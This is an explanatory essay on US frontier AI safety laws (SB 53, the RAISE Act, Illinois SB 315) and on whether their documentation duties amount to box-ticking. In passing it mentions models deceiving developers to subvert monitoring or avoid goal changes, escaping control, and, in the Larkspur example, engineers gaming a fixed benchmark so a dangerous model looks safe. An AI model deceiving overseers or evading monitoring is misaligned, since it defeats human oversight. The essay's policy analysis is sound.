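# The box-ticking critique of AI safety rules and the opposite conclusions drawn from it

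## What frontier AI safety laws require

Frontier AI safety laws are meant to prevent disasters involving the most capable general-purpose AI models. Three American states have passed one: California, New York and Illinois. The laws apply to frontier developers, the companies that train such models. They rely mostly on requiring each large developer to publish a document describing how it will assess and reduce severe risks, and then to follow it. The statutes call this document a "frontier AI framework", but it is more commonly called a safety framework.

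California's law, SB 53, came first, and it has drawn criticism from opposite sides. Before the governor signed it, an analyst for Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group that opposed the bill, wrote that it "penalizes the absence of paperwork, not tangible harm", a line quoted in Semafor's *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks*. In November 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for stronger AI rules, argued in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* that, without further elements, the law "falls far short" of protecting the public from catastrophe.

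People in both camps make versions of the box-ticking critique, which holds that rules of this sort produce documents or formal steps without making anything safer. Whether the critique is fair depends first on what the laws require companies to do, and they require more than paperwork.

### Five kinds of rule

Restaurant kitchens illustrate the main ways a law can try to make an activity safer. A city might order every kitchen to install a separate sink for washing hands. This is a prescribed action, meaning the law specifies what to do and an inspector can check whether the owner has done it.

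A process mandate is looser because it requires the owner only to carry out or document a procedure, whatever the result. The owner might have to write a hygiene plan and log the fridge's temperature twice a day. If the rule requires nothing more, an owner who records that the fridge is too warm has still complied.

A disclosure duty requires a restaurant owner to share certain information, such as which dishes contain nuts. A performance test requires a measurement and defines what counts as failing. For example, an inspector swabs the counter and closes the kitchen if the bacterial count is above the limit. An outcome rule attaches consequences to the harm itself, so the owner may run the kitchen however he likes but must pay if a customer gets food poisoning.

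The box-ticking critique is aimed mainly at process mandates and disclosure duties, because they allow paper compliance. A restaurant owner, for example, can satisfy either kind of rule while the kitchen stays as dirty as before. Such rules can still be useful. A cook who has to write down the temperature may notice that the fridge is broken, and a customer with an allergy may read the menu and order something else. But the law requires only the log or the menu, so any gain in safety depends on somebody acting on what is written there.

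### What SB 53 requires, step by step

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025 (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). The law took effect on January 1, 2026 (law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law*, 2025).

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the law's duties apply only to large frontier developers. In October 2025, outside analysts thought that only a few models had crossed the computing threshold,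 including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, according to Singer and Phillips-Robins's Carnegie Endowment for International Peace commentary, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (2025). The analysts expected other major labs to cross it soon.

The law also covers only a narrow set of harms. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes ordinary harms such as biased hiring decisions or bad medical advice to one patient.

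A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework covering ten topics. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards apply when a model reaches one, and how the company reviews both before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. Other topics include the use of outside assessors, the security of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), incident response, and the risk that a model used inside the company will get around the company's oversight. The company must review the framework at least once a year and publish the new version with a justification within 30 days of any material change.

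The statute sets no minimum for any of this. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators, describes the bill as requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. On that reading, a company that uses no outside assessors could cover the topic by saying so.

Some AI developers had voluntarily written such a document before SB 53 required one. In a letter reproduced in the same analysis, the AI developer Anthropic cited its own Responsible Scaling Policy, which details how it evaluates and reduces risks as its models become more capable, and wrote that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted similar approaches. The legislature said it made the practice mandatory because not every developer's reporting was consistent or sufficient.

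Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. The "system cards" that many companies already publish with new models can serve as the report if they contain this information. Companies may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

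Release reports do not cover models that a company uses only internally. For these models, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any catastrophic-risk assessment. The summaries are not public, and they are due every three months unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule.

**Incident reports.** A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The only category that doesn't require actual harm covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test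 designed to provoke it and must show materially increased catastrophic risk. Singer and Phillips-Robins note that this high bar reduces the burden on companies but gives less information to the governments that will have to deal with later harms.

**Whistleblowers.** Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents may report a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the act, to the attorney general, federal authorities or their superiors. The company may not forbid these reports or punish employees for making them. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to each person who uses it. Contractors don't have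 these protections, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out that this leaves out third parties such as auditors and red-teamers, who attack a model to find its flaws.

**Penalties.** Only the attorney general can sue for the act's civil penalties, and only large frontier developers face them. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest companies in that class, those earning just over $500 million.

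### Which duties concern documents and which concern conduct

Most of these duties require a company to write documents and then publish or file them: the framework, the release report, the summaries of internal risk and the incident reports. A release report has to give the results of the risk assessments, but no result counts as failing, so SB 53 contains no performance test. It contains no outcome rule either. If a model contributed to the deaths of sixty people, its developer would owe no penalty under SB 53 as long as it had followed its framework, published and filed the required documents, made no materially false statements and reported the incident on time. The act does not change liability under other laws. The Chamber of Progress analyst was right that the act's penalties do not depend on harm.

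The penalties apply to more than missing paperwork. A frontier developer may not retaliate against a protected whistleblower or make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, though reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. A large developer must also comply with its own framework, and this is the duty in SB 53 that most affects what a company does with its models.

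If a company's framework commits it to withhold any model that passes a certain threshold for biological-weapons knowledge until a named safeguard is working, releasing such a model without the safeguard breaks the law, even if every document is in order and nobody is hurt. If the framework commits the company only to "consider appropriate safeguards" at that threshold, the same release probably doesn't break the law. The strength of the legal duty therefore depends on how firm a commitment the company chooses to make. The company can also weaken the framework later if it publishes the change and a justification, and SB 53 doesn't limit how far the revision may go.

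The act also doesn't require any agency to check whether developers follow their frameworks. The Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports that developers file, but the attorney general would have to learn of a broken promise in a framework some other way, perhaps from a whistleblower or the company's own publications.

### The vetoed bill and the laws that followed

A year earlier, California had considered a stronger bill, the California Legislature's *SB 1047*, by State Senator Scott Wiener, who also wrote SB 53. SB 1047 contained many process mandates, including a written safety protocol much like a framework, but it also set two conditions for what the protocol said. The protocol had to specify protections that, if carried out, would meet the developer's duty to take reasonable care against producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning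 mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage from certain causes, or harm of similar gravity. It also had to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for an outsider to tell whether the company had followed them. SB 53 has no equivalent of either condition.

SB 1047 also prescribed a specific action. Before starting to train a model, developers would have had to build in the ability to shut it down completely. The bill would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required a yearly outside audit of whether the developer was obeying the law and its own protocol. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 percent for a repeat violation. The bill covered models that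 cost more than $100 million to train, so the maximum penalty for a first violation of this kind would have started at about $10 million.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, mainly because it singled out models by size and cost instead of by how people use them, which he said could give the public "a false sense of security". He then commissioned an expert report that SB 53 drew on, although the new bill kept the same computing threshold. Late amendments, listed by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, scaled SB 53 back further. They dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million.

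New York's law changed in a similar way. The version its legislature passed in June 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, barred a large developer from deploying a model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The bill became law on December 19, 2025, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025). On March 27, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment that replaced its contents, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The replacement, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026), follows SB 53 closely, often word for word. It drops the ban on risky deployment and cuts the penalties to a tenth of what they were.

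Illinois used the same template but restored the audit requirement. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. The law requires a yearly independent audit, which Dougherty (2026) described in Capitol News Illinois as the first such requirement in the country. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contains the details, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) compares it with the other two laws.

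| | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York, final text) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | Vetoed 2024 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Standard for the written plan | Must satisfy a duty of reasonable care | None; must describe the company's approach | None; must describe it "in detail" | None; must describe the company's approach |
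| Ban on release at unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No | No |
| Compliance audit | Yearly | No | No | Yearly |
| Normal deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | 10%, then 30%, of training compute cost for the gravest violations | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

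New York's law creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write rules. The office may consider further reporting and publication duties, including a requirement that companies send it their frameworks. California's legislature kept such decisions for itself. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have let the attorney general change by regulation which developers the law covers, but under the final text, the state's Department of Technology can recommend new definitions each year but cannot adopt them.

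## Five different complaints called box-ticking

Critics use "box-ticking" for at least five different complaints about AI safety rules, and each needs different evidence. One critic may mean that the required work achieves nothing, another that companies write good plans and ignore them, and a third that the paperwork keeps the best engineers from testing the model. An official in New York's new AI office who hears the state's rules called "box-ticking" can't tell from the phrase what to change.

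| Complaint | What would have to be true | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Uselessness: the work achieves nothing | No decision that affects safety would change, at any company the duty covers, if the duty disappeared | A test that a company ran, a release it delayed or a flaw that an outsider spotted because of the duty |
| Detachment: the organization doesn't do what its documents describe | The people who run the activity ignore the documents or don't know about them | Spot checks that find staff following the documents even when it costs them something |
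| Target-chasing: staff serve the measured item and neglect the risk | Staff can improve the measurement while the risk stays the same or grows, and they do | A separate measurement of the same risk that improves in step |
| False reassurance: the paperwork makes people feel safer than they are | Somebody drops a precaution because the document exists, and the danger is greater than they think | Evidence that readers keep up their own checks, or that the document is accurate |
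| Diversion: the paperwork takes skilled people away from safety work | The writers would otherwise do safety work, and that work would reduce risk by more than the paperwork does | Records showing that the safety work continued as before, or that extra staff did the writing |

The claim that the rules are useless is the hardest of these to establish, because it covers every company under the duty. A critic might show that one careful developer's risk report changed nothing, since the developer would have run the same tests anyway. But the less careful companies matter most, and they might stop testing or publishing if the law let them. A single good effect refutes the strict form of the complaint. The critic can then argue that the benefit is too small to justify the burden, which may be right but requires estimating both.

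A document can be useful even if it doesn't match a company's conduct. If a company publishes a promise to keep a safeguard running and then switches the safeguard off, a whistleblower or prosecutor can compare the promise with what the company did.

### Ceremony, symbols and rituals

The idea of detachment comes from the sociology of organizations. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organizations adopt many formal structures because society expects them, whether or not they help with the work. For example, a factory's customers and lenders may think that any proper company has a safety committee. The factory sets one up and gains legitimacy, credit and a better chance of survival. But the committee's rules would slow production, so the managers avoid inspecting the production line too closely and keep the committee apart from it, which makes the committee's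 meetings ceremonial. Meyer and Rowan called this separation decoupling.

On this account, the ceremony benefits the company even if it does nothing for safety, so the company might continue it after a legal duty is repealed. If some of the safety frameworks that AI developers wrote voluntarily were ceremonial, the law did not cause that.

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, studied what happens when the expectation does come from a law. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work without defining it, which left employers to decide what compliance looked like. The law professor Ari Waldman sets out Edelman's account in stages in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020). Personnel managers and lawyers interpret the vague law and tend to see it as a risk of lawsuits. They create policies, complaint procedures and diversity offices, which other companies copy. Companies then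 steer employees with grievances into these internal procedures, where company staff decide what the law means. Eventually judges treat the existence of the procedures as evidence that the employer doesn't discriminate. Edelman called the result "symbolic compliance" and the whole process "legal endogeneity", because the law's meaning comes from the companies it is supposed to control.

*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) tested the part about judges on a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. Over that period, judges became more likely to infer from the mere presence of such structures that an employer had not discriminated. *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) used the same data to study who won the cases. It counted a judge as deferring to a policy only if the judge relied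 on it without examining whether it was adequate, or despite strong evidence that it wasn't. Across the sample, judges deferred to about as many structures as they examined, and employers were much more likely to win when judges deferred.

In one New York case from 2000, an employee accused her supervisor of harassment. The company's policy required her to report harassment to her immediate supervisor first, and it didn't promise to protect her from retaliation. The judge acknowledged these defects but still ruled for the employer, writing that "any reasonable policy will do". Other judges examined employers' rules more closely. In a 1986 case against Mississippi Power & Light, the company said its rule against employing relatives had prevented it from promoting a woman whose husband worked there. The court found that the company had not applied the rule to many men whose wives worked there,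 and the woman won.

The statistics don't prove that deference decided the cases. A judge who already believes the employer may cite its policies as one more reason to rule in its favor. The researchers controlled for the judge's politics, the type of claim and several facts about the plaintiff, but not for the strength of the evidence on each side. They also cited research showing that formal structures can work when they set hiring goals and hold the organization accountable for meeting them.

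Waldman found similar habits in how companies handle privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to write an impact assessment before they use personal data in ways that put people at high risk. Waldman calls such duties "process-oriented escape hatches", because a company can point to the paperwork to avoid liability. One article in an industry journal spent most of its length on how the assessments could reduce a company's exposure to fines, rather than on the risk to the people whose data it holds. In an interview with the privacy scholar Daniel Solove, Waldman said that technology companies "are really good at neutering process into check-box compliance".

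Waldman's evidence shows this happens, but not how often. He drew on interviews, a survey, trade conferences and industry publications, and he acknowledges that many privacy officers work hard to protect consumers. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, whose research he discusses, interviewed leading privacy officers and found that they treated the law as a minimum. Waldman's earlier interviews suggest how both findings could be true. Privacy officers wrote company-wide rules, while many engineers made privacy decisions case by case and put speed first. Waldman wants to reform privacy law and still sees a role for compliance staff.

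The accounting scholar Michael Power made a similar argument about the people who check organizations. In *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997), he argued that auditors often examine an organization's system for controlling its work instead of the work itself, because the system leaves records. Outsiders take comfort from the audit anyway, so the ritual can give them false reassurance. In *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2021), Power described how audit trails encourage staff to keep producing records for auditors, but added that auditing is "not inherently value-subverting" and may even add value.

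Target-chasing depends on a gap between what a rule measures and what its authors want. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, gives a Cold War example. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". The Soviet Union then developed a missile that entered an orbital path but came down on its target before completing a circle, so it never counted as being in orbit. The negotiators kept the ban and corrected its wording, and in 1979 the Soviet Union agreed to a version that named such missiles.

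An imperfect measurement can still be worth using. The same article points out that a speed limit of 55 miles per hour forbids some safe driving and allows some dangerous driving. But drivers can follow it, and police can enforce it, much more easily than an order to "drive safely".

### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance plane, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan after refueling in midair, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most likely overflowed during refueling and touched a very hot pipe. In 1969, 1979 and 1989, the plane's manufacturers had introduced the design flaws that made this possible.

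The Nimrod had a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a machine is safe enough for a particular use. Regulations introduced in 2002 required safety cases for military aircraft so that engineers would find potentially catastrophic hazards before they caused an accident. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, and the Ministry of Defence team responsible for the plane prepared the Nimrod's safety case between 2001 and 2005. It cost more than £400,000, according to the official review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

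Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who later became a judge, led that review, known as the Nimrod Review. In his 2009 summary, *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems had left 40 percent of the hazards "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified". The fire hazard from the hot pipe was in both groups. At meetings to hand over the work in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished and deliberately did not disclose how much remained. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports. The ministry's team also signed it off without reading the reports carefully, and later rated the fire hazard "Tolerable". In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had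 applied its own procedures, and apologized.

Haddon-Cave traced much of this to an assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. People who believed that had little reason to look for danger, and the safety case became a "tickbox" exercise. The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's home base could have corrected them, but Haddon-Cave (2017) said in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that none of them had helped to write the safety case and very few knew it existed.

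Several of the five complaints fit this case. The document was detached from the work of flying and maintaining the plane. The people who wrote it were target-chasing, because they aimed for a finished document instead of a safer aircraft. It also gave false reassurance, which people could get without reading it because it looked complete.

The evidence of diversion is weaker. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* says the safety case diverted resources from managing safety, and puts the consultancy fees for a second Nimrod safety case at more than £3 million. But spending on consultants doesn't show that anyone neglected the aircraft to write the document, and the people who knew the plane best had spent too little time on the document.

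Haddon-Cave also judged the safety case "virtually worthless", as quoted in Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*. He was judging one document, not making the general complaint that safety cases are useless, and he recommended that the ministry keep them. He concluded that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have identified the fire risks, that someone would then have dealt with them, and that XV230 would not have been lost. The safety case had been the best opportunity to find flaws that engineers had missed for decades, and abolishing safety cases would have removed that kind of opportunity for every other aircraft.

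His recommendations addressed the faults he had found. Military safety cases were often long and obscure, and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, so he wanted them to be short, readable and proportionate to the danger. Outside consultants wrote them, sometimes without having seen the aircraft, so he wanted the military to write its own, with a major role for crews and maintenance staff. The safety cases also tended to argue that an aircraft was safe instead of examining how it might not be, so he proposed calling them "risk cases".

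He also criticized auditors for checking process rather than substance. A former railway inspector had made the same complaint to the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash, saying that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

The claim that a better safety case would have saved XV230 is one investigator's judgment about one accident. It is plausible because the hot pipe was already on the list of hazards and only had to be followed up. But it doesn't show how often safety cases prevent accidents elsewhere, and in *Safety Cases* (2020) researchers were still working out which methods could answer that question. British regulators kept safety cases anyway and taught people how safety cases fail. The Military Aviation Authority's manual on safety cases for aircraft, *MASSC Issue 3*, includes a chapter on common pitfalls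 that uses the Nimrod as an example. The Office for Nuclear Regulation gives its inspectors a list of the shortcomings that Haddon-Cave identified.

### One duty, five ways to fail

A hypothetical frontier developer, Larkspur, must publish a risk assessment before it releases a new model. Part of the assessment must cover whether the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Larkspur publishes the assessment on time, and critics call it box-ticking.

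They might mean that it is useless. Perhaps Larkspur would have run the same tests, made the same decision and published the same results without the law, and nobody outside the company has any use for the extra document. If that is true of every other developer too, the legislature should repeal the duty, because complying takes work and brings no benefit. This is the only one of the five complaints that supports repeal without a further premise. The complaint is wrong if a rival company ran its first biological test only because it had to publish a result.

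Or Larkspur's safety staff might write an excellent assessment concluding that the model is safe to release only with a filter that blocks questions about dangerous viruses. The product team has promised customers the model on June 1, and it releases the model that day even though the filter isn't working. This is detachment, and the remedy is to make the release depend partly on the assessment. The executive who approves releases could have to confirm that every safeguard in the assessment is working, and someone outside the product team could check. SB 53's duty to follow the safety framework already helps if the company's framework contains a firm commitment. Repealing the duty to publish wouldn't stop the product team from doing this again, and outsiders would no longer have a written condition to hold it to.

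In an example of target-chasing, Larkspur measures the danger with 200 fixed questions and publishes the share that the model answers correctly. Its engineers train the model to refuse those questions. The score falls from 60 percent to 5 percent, but an amateur who rewords the questions still gets the answers. The solution is a better measurement, such as new questions that the engineers haven't seen. Removing the duty would give the engineers less reason to manipulate the score, but it wouldn't make the model safer.

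Even an accurate assessment could mislead people. Suppose Larkspur's testers had two days with an early version of the model, and the company reports that they "found no significant risk". A state official reads this and cancels planned independent tests. After an accident, a judge accepts the assessment as proof that Larkspur took reasonable care, much as some judges accepted employers' harassment policies. To prevent this, the law could make Larkspur state how long the testers worked, which version they used and what they didn't test. An adequacy review could show the official whether the company's approach was good enough to rely on. Repeal would make sense only if readers kept trusting such documents too much, whatever warnings they contained, and if that harm outweighed the value of the information.

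The last possible complaint is that paperwork diverts staff from safety testing. Larkspur has six people who can run biological tests, and three states each want the assessment in a different format. The six spend three of the eight weeks before release on the paperwork, or 18 person-weeks, and cancel a test of whether the model can help someone modify a virus. The states could accept a single, shorter document, and Larkspur could hire someone else to write it. Repeal would also free the 18 person-weeks, but it would be the better choice only if the lost test was worth more than the assessment, no shorter version would do, and Larkspur would use the time for testing.

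A remedy for one of these problems can make another worse. If Larkspur has to describe the limits of its tests in detail, the official is less likely to be misled, but the six testers have more to write. Haddon-Cave's proposals involved a similar trade-off, since crews and maintenance staff who help write a safety case have less time for the aircraft. He still wanted them to help, but he also wanted the document to be much shorter.

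## The industry argument for fewer rules

Technology trade groups that opposed SB 53 in 2025 combined several of these complaints and concluded that California should ask less of AI developers. They spread their reasoning over letters, articles and private meetings, but it fits together as an argument with four premises:

1. The law penalizes companies for missing documents, not for harm.
2. The documents do not reduce the risk of a catastrophe.
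3. Producing them costs money and the time of skilled staff.
4. No better rule is available at an acceptable cost.

The conclusion is that the legislature should drop the duty, or narrow it, and put nothing in its place.

The opponents argued for the first three premises but rarely stated the fourth, which the conclusion needs. A legislature that drops a useless duty still has to decide whether to replace it. A city that finds restaurants' hygiene logs useless could just stop requiring them, or it could replace them with inspections in which someone swabs the counters.

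### Who said what about SB 53

In the sentence quoted by Semafor, the Chamber of Progress analyst wrote that SB 53 penalized missing paperwork and would create "a compliance minefield without clear standards". The second complaint doesn't clearly favor repeal, because a company that can't tell how good its safety framework has to be would benefit from either repeal or a law that specified the standard.

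The group explained its reasons more fully in a letter that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed in July 2025. The group wrote that the bill demanded "an impractical level of detailed planning and documentation" for every conceivable misuse. It said developers would prepare for "hypothetical risks rather than addressing actual, demonstrable harms", and startups would have less time and money for new products. It also feared that published reports would reveal business secrets and show attackers where a model was weak.

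The letter addressed an early draft. The revenue threshold in the final law exempts nearly all startups from most of the duties.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. In a letter that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed in September, they objected to "a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error". They mostly wanted a narrower duty. For example, they asked for 60 days to correct a violation before paying a penalty, and for enforcement to focus on serious failures. But they complained that the bill ignored small developers with dangerous models, which is an argument for covering more companies.

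The $1 million is a maximum, and the amount depends on how severe the violation is. Still, the groups had a point about honest mistakes. Amendments agreed in July would have given a company 30 days to fix a minor violation, such as a late report, before paying anything. Legislators later replaced that system of penalties, and the final law has no grace period. They could have restored the grace period without weakening the rest of the act.

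The paperwork complaint also appears in *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry*, a column from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. But the columnist says ChatGPT largely wrote the first two paragraphs, including the line that "some argue" the law penalizes paperwork instead of harmful outcomes. The line is unattributed, so it may only repeat what Chamber of Progress had said. The columnist approved of the summary, and wrote without ChatGPT's help that regulations typically "focus on paperwork errors" and that government should regulate AI "as little as possible". The column is good evidence of the columnist's general view of regulation, but not of R Street's view of SB 53.

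Much of the lobbying against SB 53 was private. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, published in September 2025, reported that opponents had complained about needless paperwork mostly in Senator Wiener's office. A year earlier they had campaigned loudly against SB 1047, mainly over liability. Some companies were also milder in public than their trade groups. After Newsom signed SB 53, Meta called it "a positive step", according to Tech Policy Press' *California signed a landmark AI safety law*, while trade groups whose members include some leading AI companies had asked him to veto it.

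### OpenAI's letter and the comparison with CEQA

OpenAI made a different objection. In a letter to Newsom dated August 11, Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, asked California to treat a developer as compliant with its rules if the developer had signed the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI or a safety agreement with a US federal agency (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*).

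Lehane objected to duplication; he did not argue that safety documents were useless. OpenAI had announced that it would sign the European code and had agreed to work with a federal center on testing its models for national security risks. Lehane argued that a state could not do such testing itself, because some of it requires sensitive information and national security expertise. He also warned against inadvertently creating a "California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) for AI innovation".

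CEQA, which Governor Ronald Reagan signed in 1970, requires state and local agencies to study a project's environmental effects before they approve it. An agency must publish the study and adopt feasible ways to reduce serious harm. But the act sets no limit on how much traffic, noise or pollution a project may cause, and an agency can approve a harmful project if it explains why the benefits outweigh the harm. Opponents can still block projects by suing over the quality of the study.

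Suppose a city approves 100 apartments on an old parking lot. A neighbor who dislikes the building sues, arguing that the city's environmental study overlooked traffic at one intersection. The judge agrees and cancels the approval until the city studies that intersection. Nobody has shown that the traffic would be too heavy, and the city can approve the same building again afterward. But two years may have passed, and the builder may have run out of money. Other builders learn to settle with neighbors who threaten to sue, and cities write longer studies. In Semafor, technology editor Reed Albergotti wrote that CEQA had "hobbled" California with long legal battles.

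SB 53 lacks the features that let opponents block a project in court over inadequate paperwork. A frontier developer doesn't need the state's approval to release a model, so a judge has no approval to cancel. Only the attorney general can sue for the act's penalties, which rules out suits for them by rivals and campaigners. The penalty for an inadequate document is a fine, and the company can keep selling the model while it contests the fine.

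The comparison works better as a warning about what SB 53 could become. CEQA itself grew in 1972, when the California Supreme Court ruled that it covered private projects that need a public permit, as well as the government's own. Albergotti reported that AI companies saw SB 53 as the start of a slippery slope. If a later amendment let any resident sue to stop a release because of a flawed risk report, SB 53 would look much more like CEQA. But legislators can reject that amendment and keep the duty to publish.

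Lehane's proposal would also have weakened the law. As Transformer pointed out, the European code requires companies to write safety frameworks and reports on their models, but not to publish them in full. A company that complied through the code could therefore have withheld documents that SB 53 makes public. The proposal would also have made paper compliance easier by counting a signature as enough, whether or not the company kept its promises.

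Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, called OpenAI's position "very disingenuous", because the company had never set out principles for the federal regulation it claimed to prefer. His criticism concerns OpenAI's motives, but duplicate reports waste time regardless of why a company complains about them.

The final law met a small part of Lehane's request. It lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard if that standard is equivalent to the law's own or stricter. After the signing, OpenAI said it was pleased to see a path toward "harmonization with the federal government", and it changed its position in 2026.

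### Penalties before anyone is hurt

Under SB 53, a company can be fined for missing documents, but also for breaking its own framework or misleading the public about catastrophic risk. Critics find it unfair that a company can owe a penalty when nobody has been hurt.

Many safety laws penalize missing records even when the omission itself injures no one. Truck drivers in the United States must record their driving hours so that inspectors can tell whether they have rested. An inspector can penalize a driver whose record is missing, even if he is wide awake and has never had a crash. If drivers could leave out the record without penalty, the ones who hadn't slept would do so.

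Waiting for harm is also a poor way to deal with the catastrophes SB 53 covers. A penalty might come too late to help, and the company might not be able to pay for the damage.

Several critics of SB 53's paperwork had also opposed SB 1047, a bill that tied its heaviest penalties to harm. In August 2024, Chamber of Progress, R Street and six other organizations asked Newsom to veto it (Chamber of Progress, *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill*, 2024). The next month, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) criticized the bill's "untenable liability risks regardless of culpability" in a coalition letter. The critics disliked much else in SB 1047, such as the shutdown requirement, so they might still accept a different rule based on harm. But Chamber of Progress did not propose one in its 2025 letter.

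### How a document can help without changing the company

A developer's published documents could reduce risk if people outside the company learned something from them and acted on it, even if publishing did not change which tests the developer ran or which models it released.

In 2025, Google reported that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model had passed an early-warning threshold for helping with serious cyberattacks, and OpenAI reported that some of its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. The expert group that Newsom had commissioned quoted both passages in its report. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then quoted them to legislators when it explained why developers should disclose the thresholds they use. The passages were useful even without any change by the companies, because legislators could see how close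 to dangerous the companies thought their own models were.

The expert group also cited the tobacco industry, which concealed its knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer. A law forcing the companies to publish their research would not have made cigarettes less harmful, but smokers would have had a better reason to quit, and governments could have acted sooner.

Some people who are skeptical of AI regulation accept this argument. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, was a prominent critic of SB 1047, yet *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argued that one of the main tasks of frontier regulation, perhaps the main one for now, is to help the public and policymakers understand how large the risks are. Its example was experiments in which models seemed to deceive their developers to avoid having their goals changed. Researchers disagree about whether models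 would do this in ordinary use, and a government that doesn't know can't easily decide how strict to be. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, a commentary from the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, likewise defended SB 53 because its disclosures give the state the data it needs to address new risks.

Published documents may also serve as evidence in court. If six developers publish frameworks that include tests for biological-weapons risk, and a seventh runs no such tests, a victim's lawyer can use those frameworks to argue that the seventh was careless. Transformer noted that the disclosures could help judges and juries decide what counts as reasonable care.

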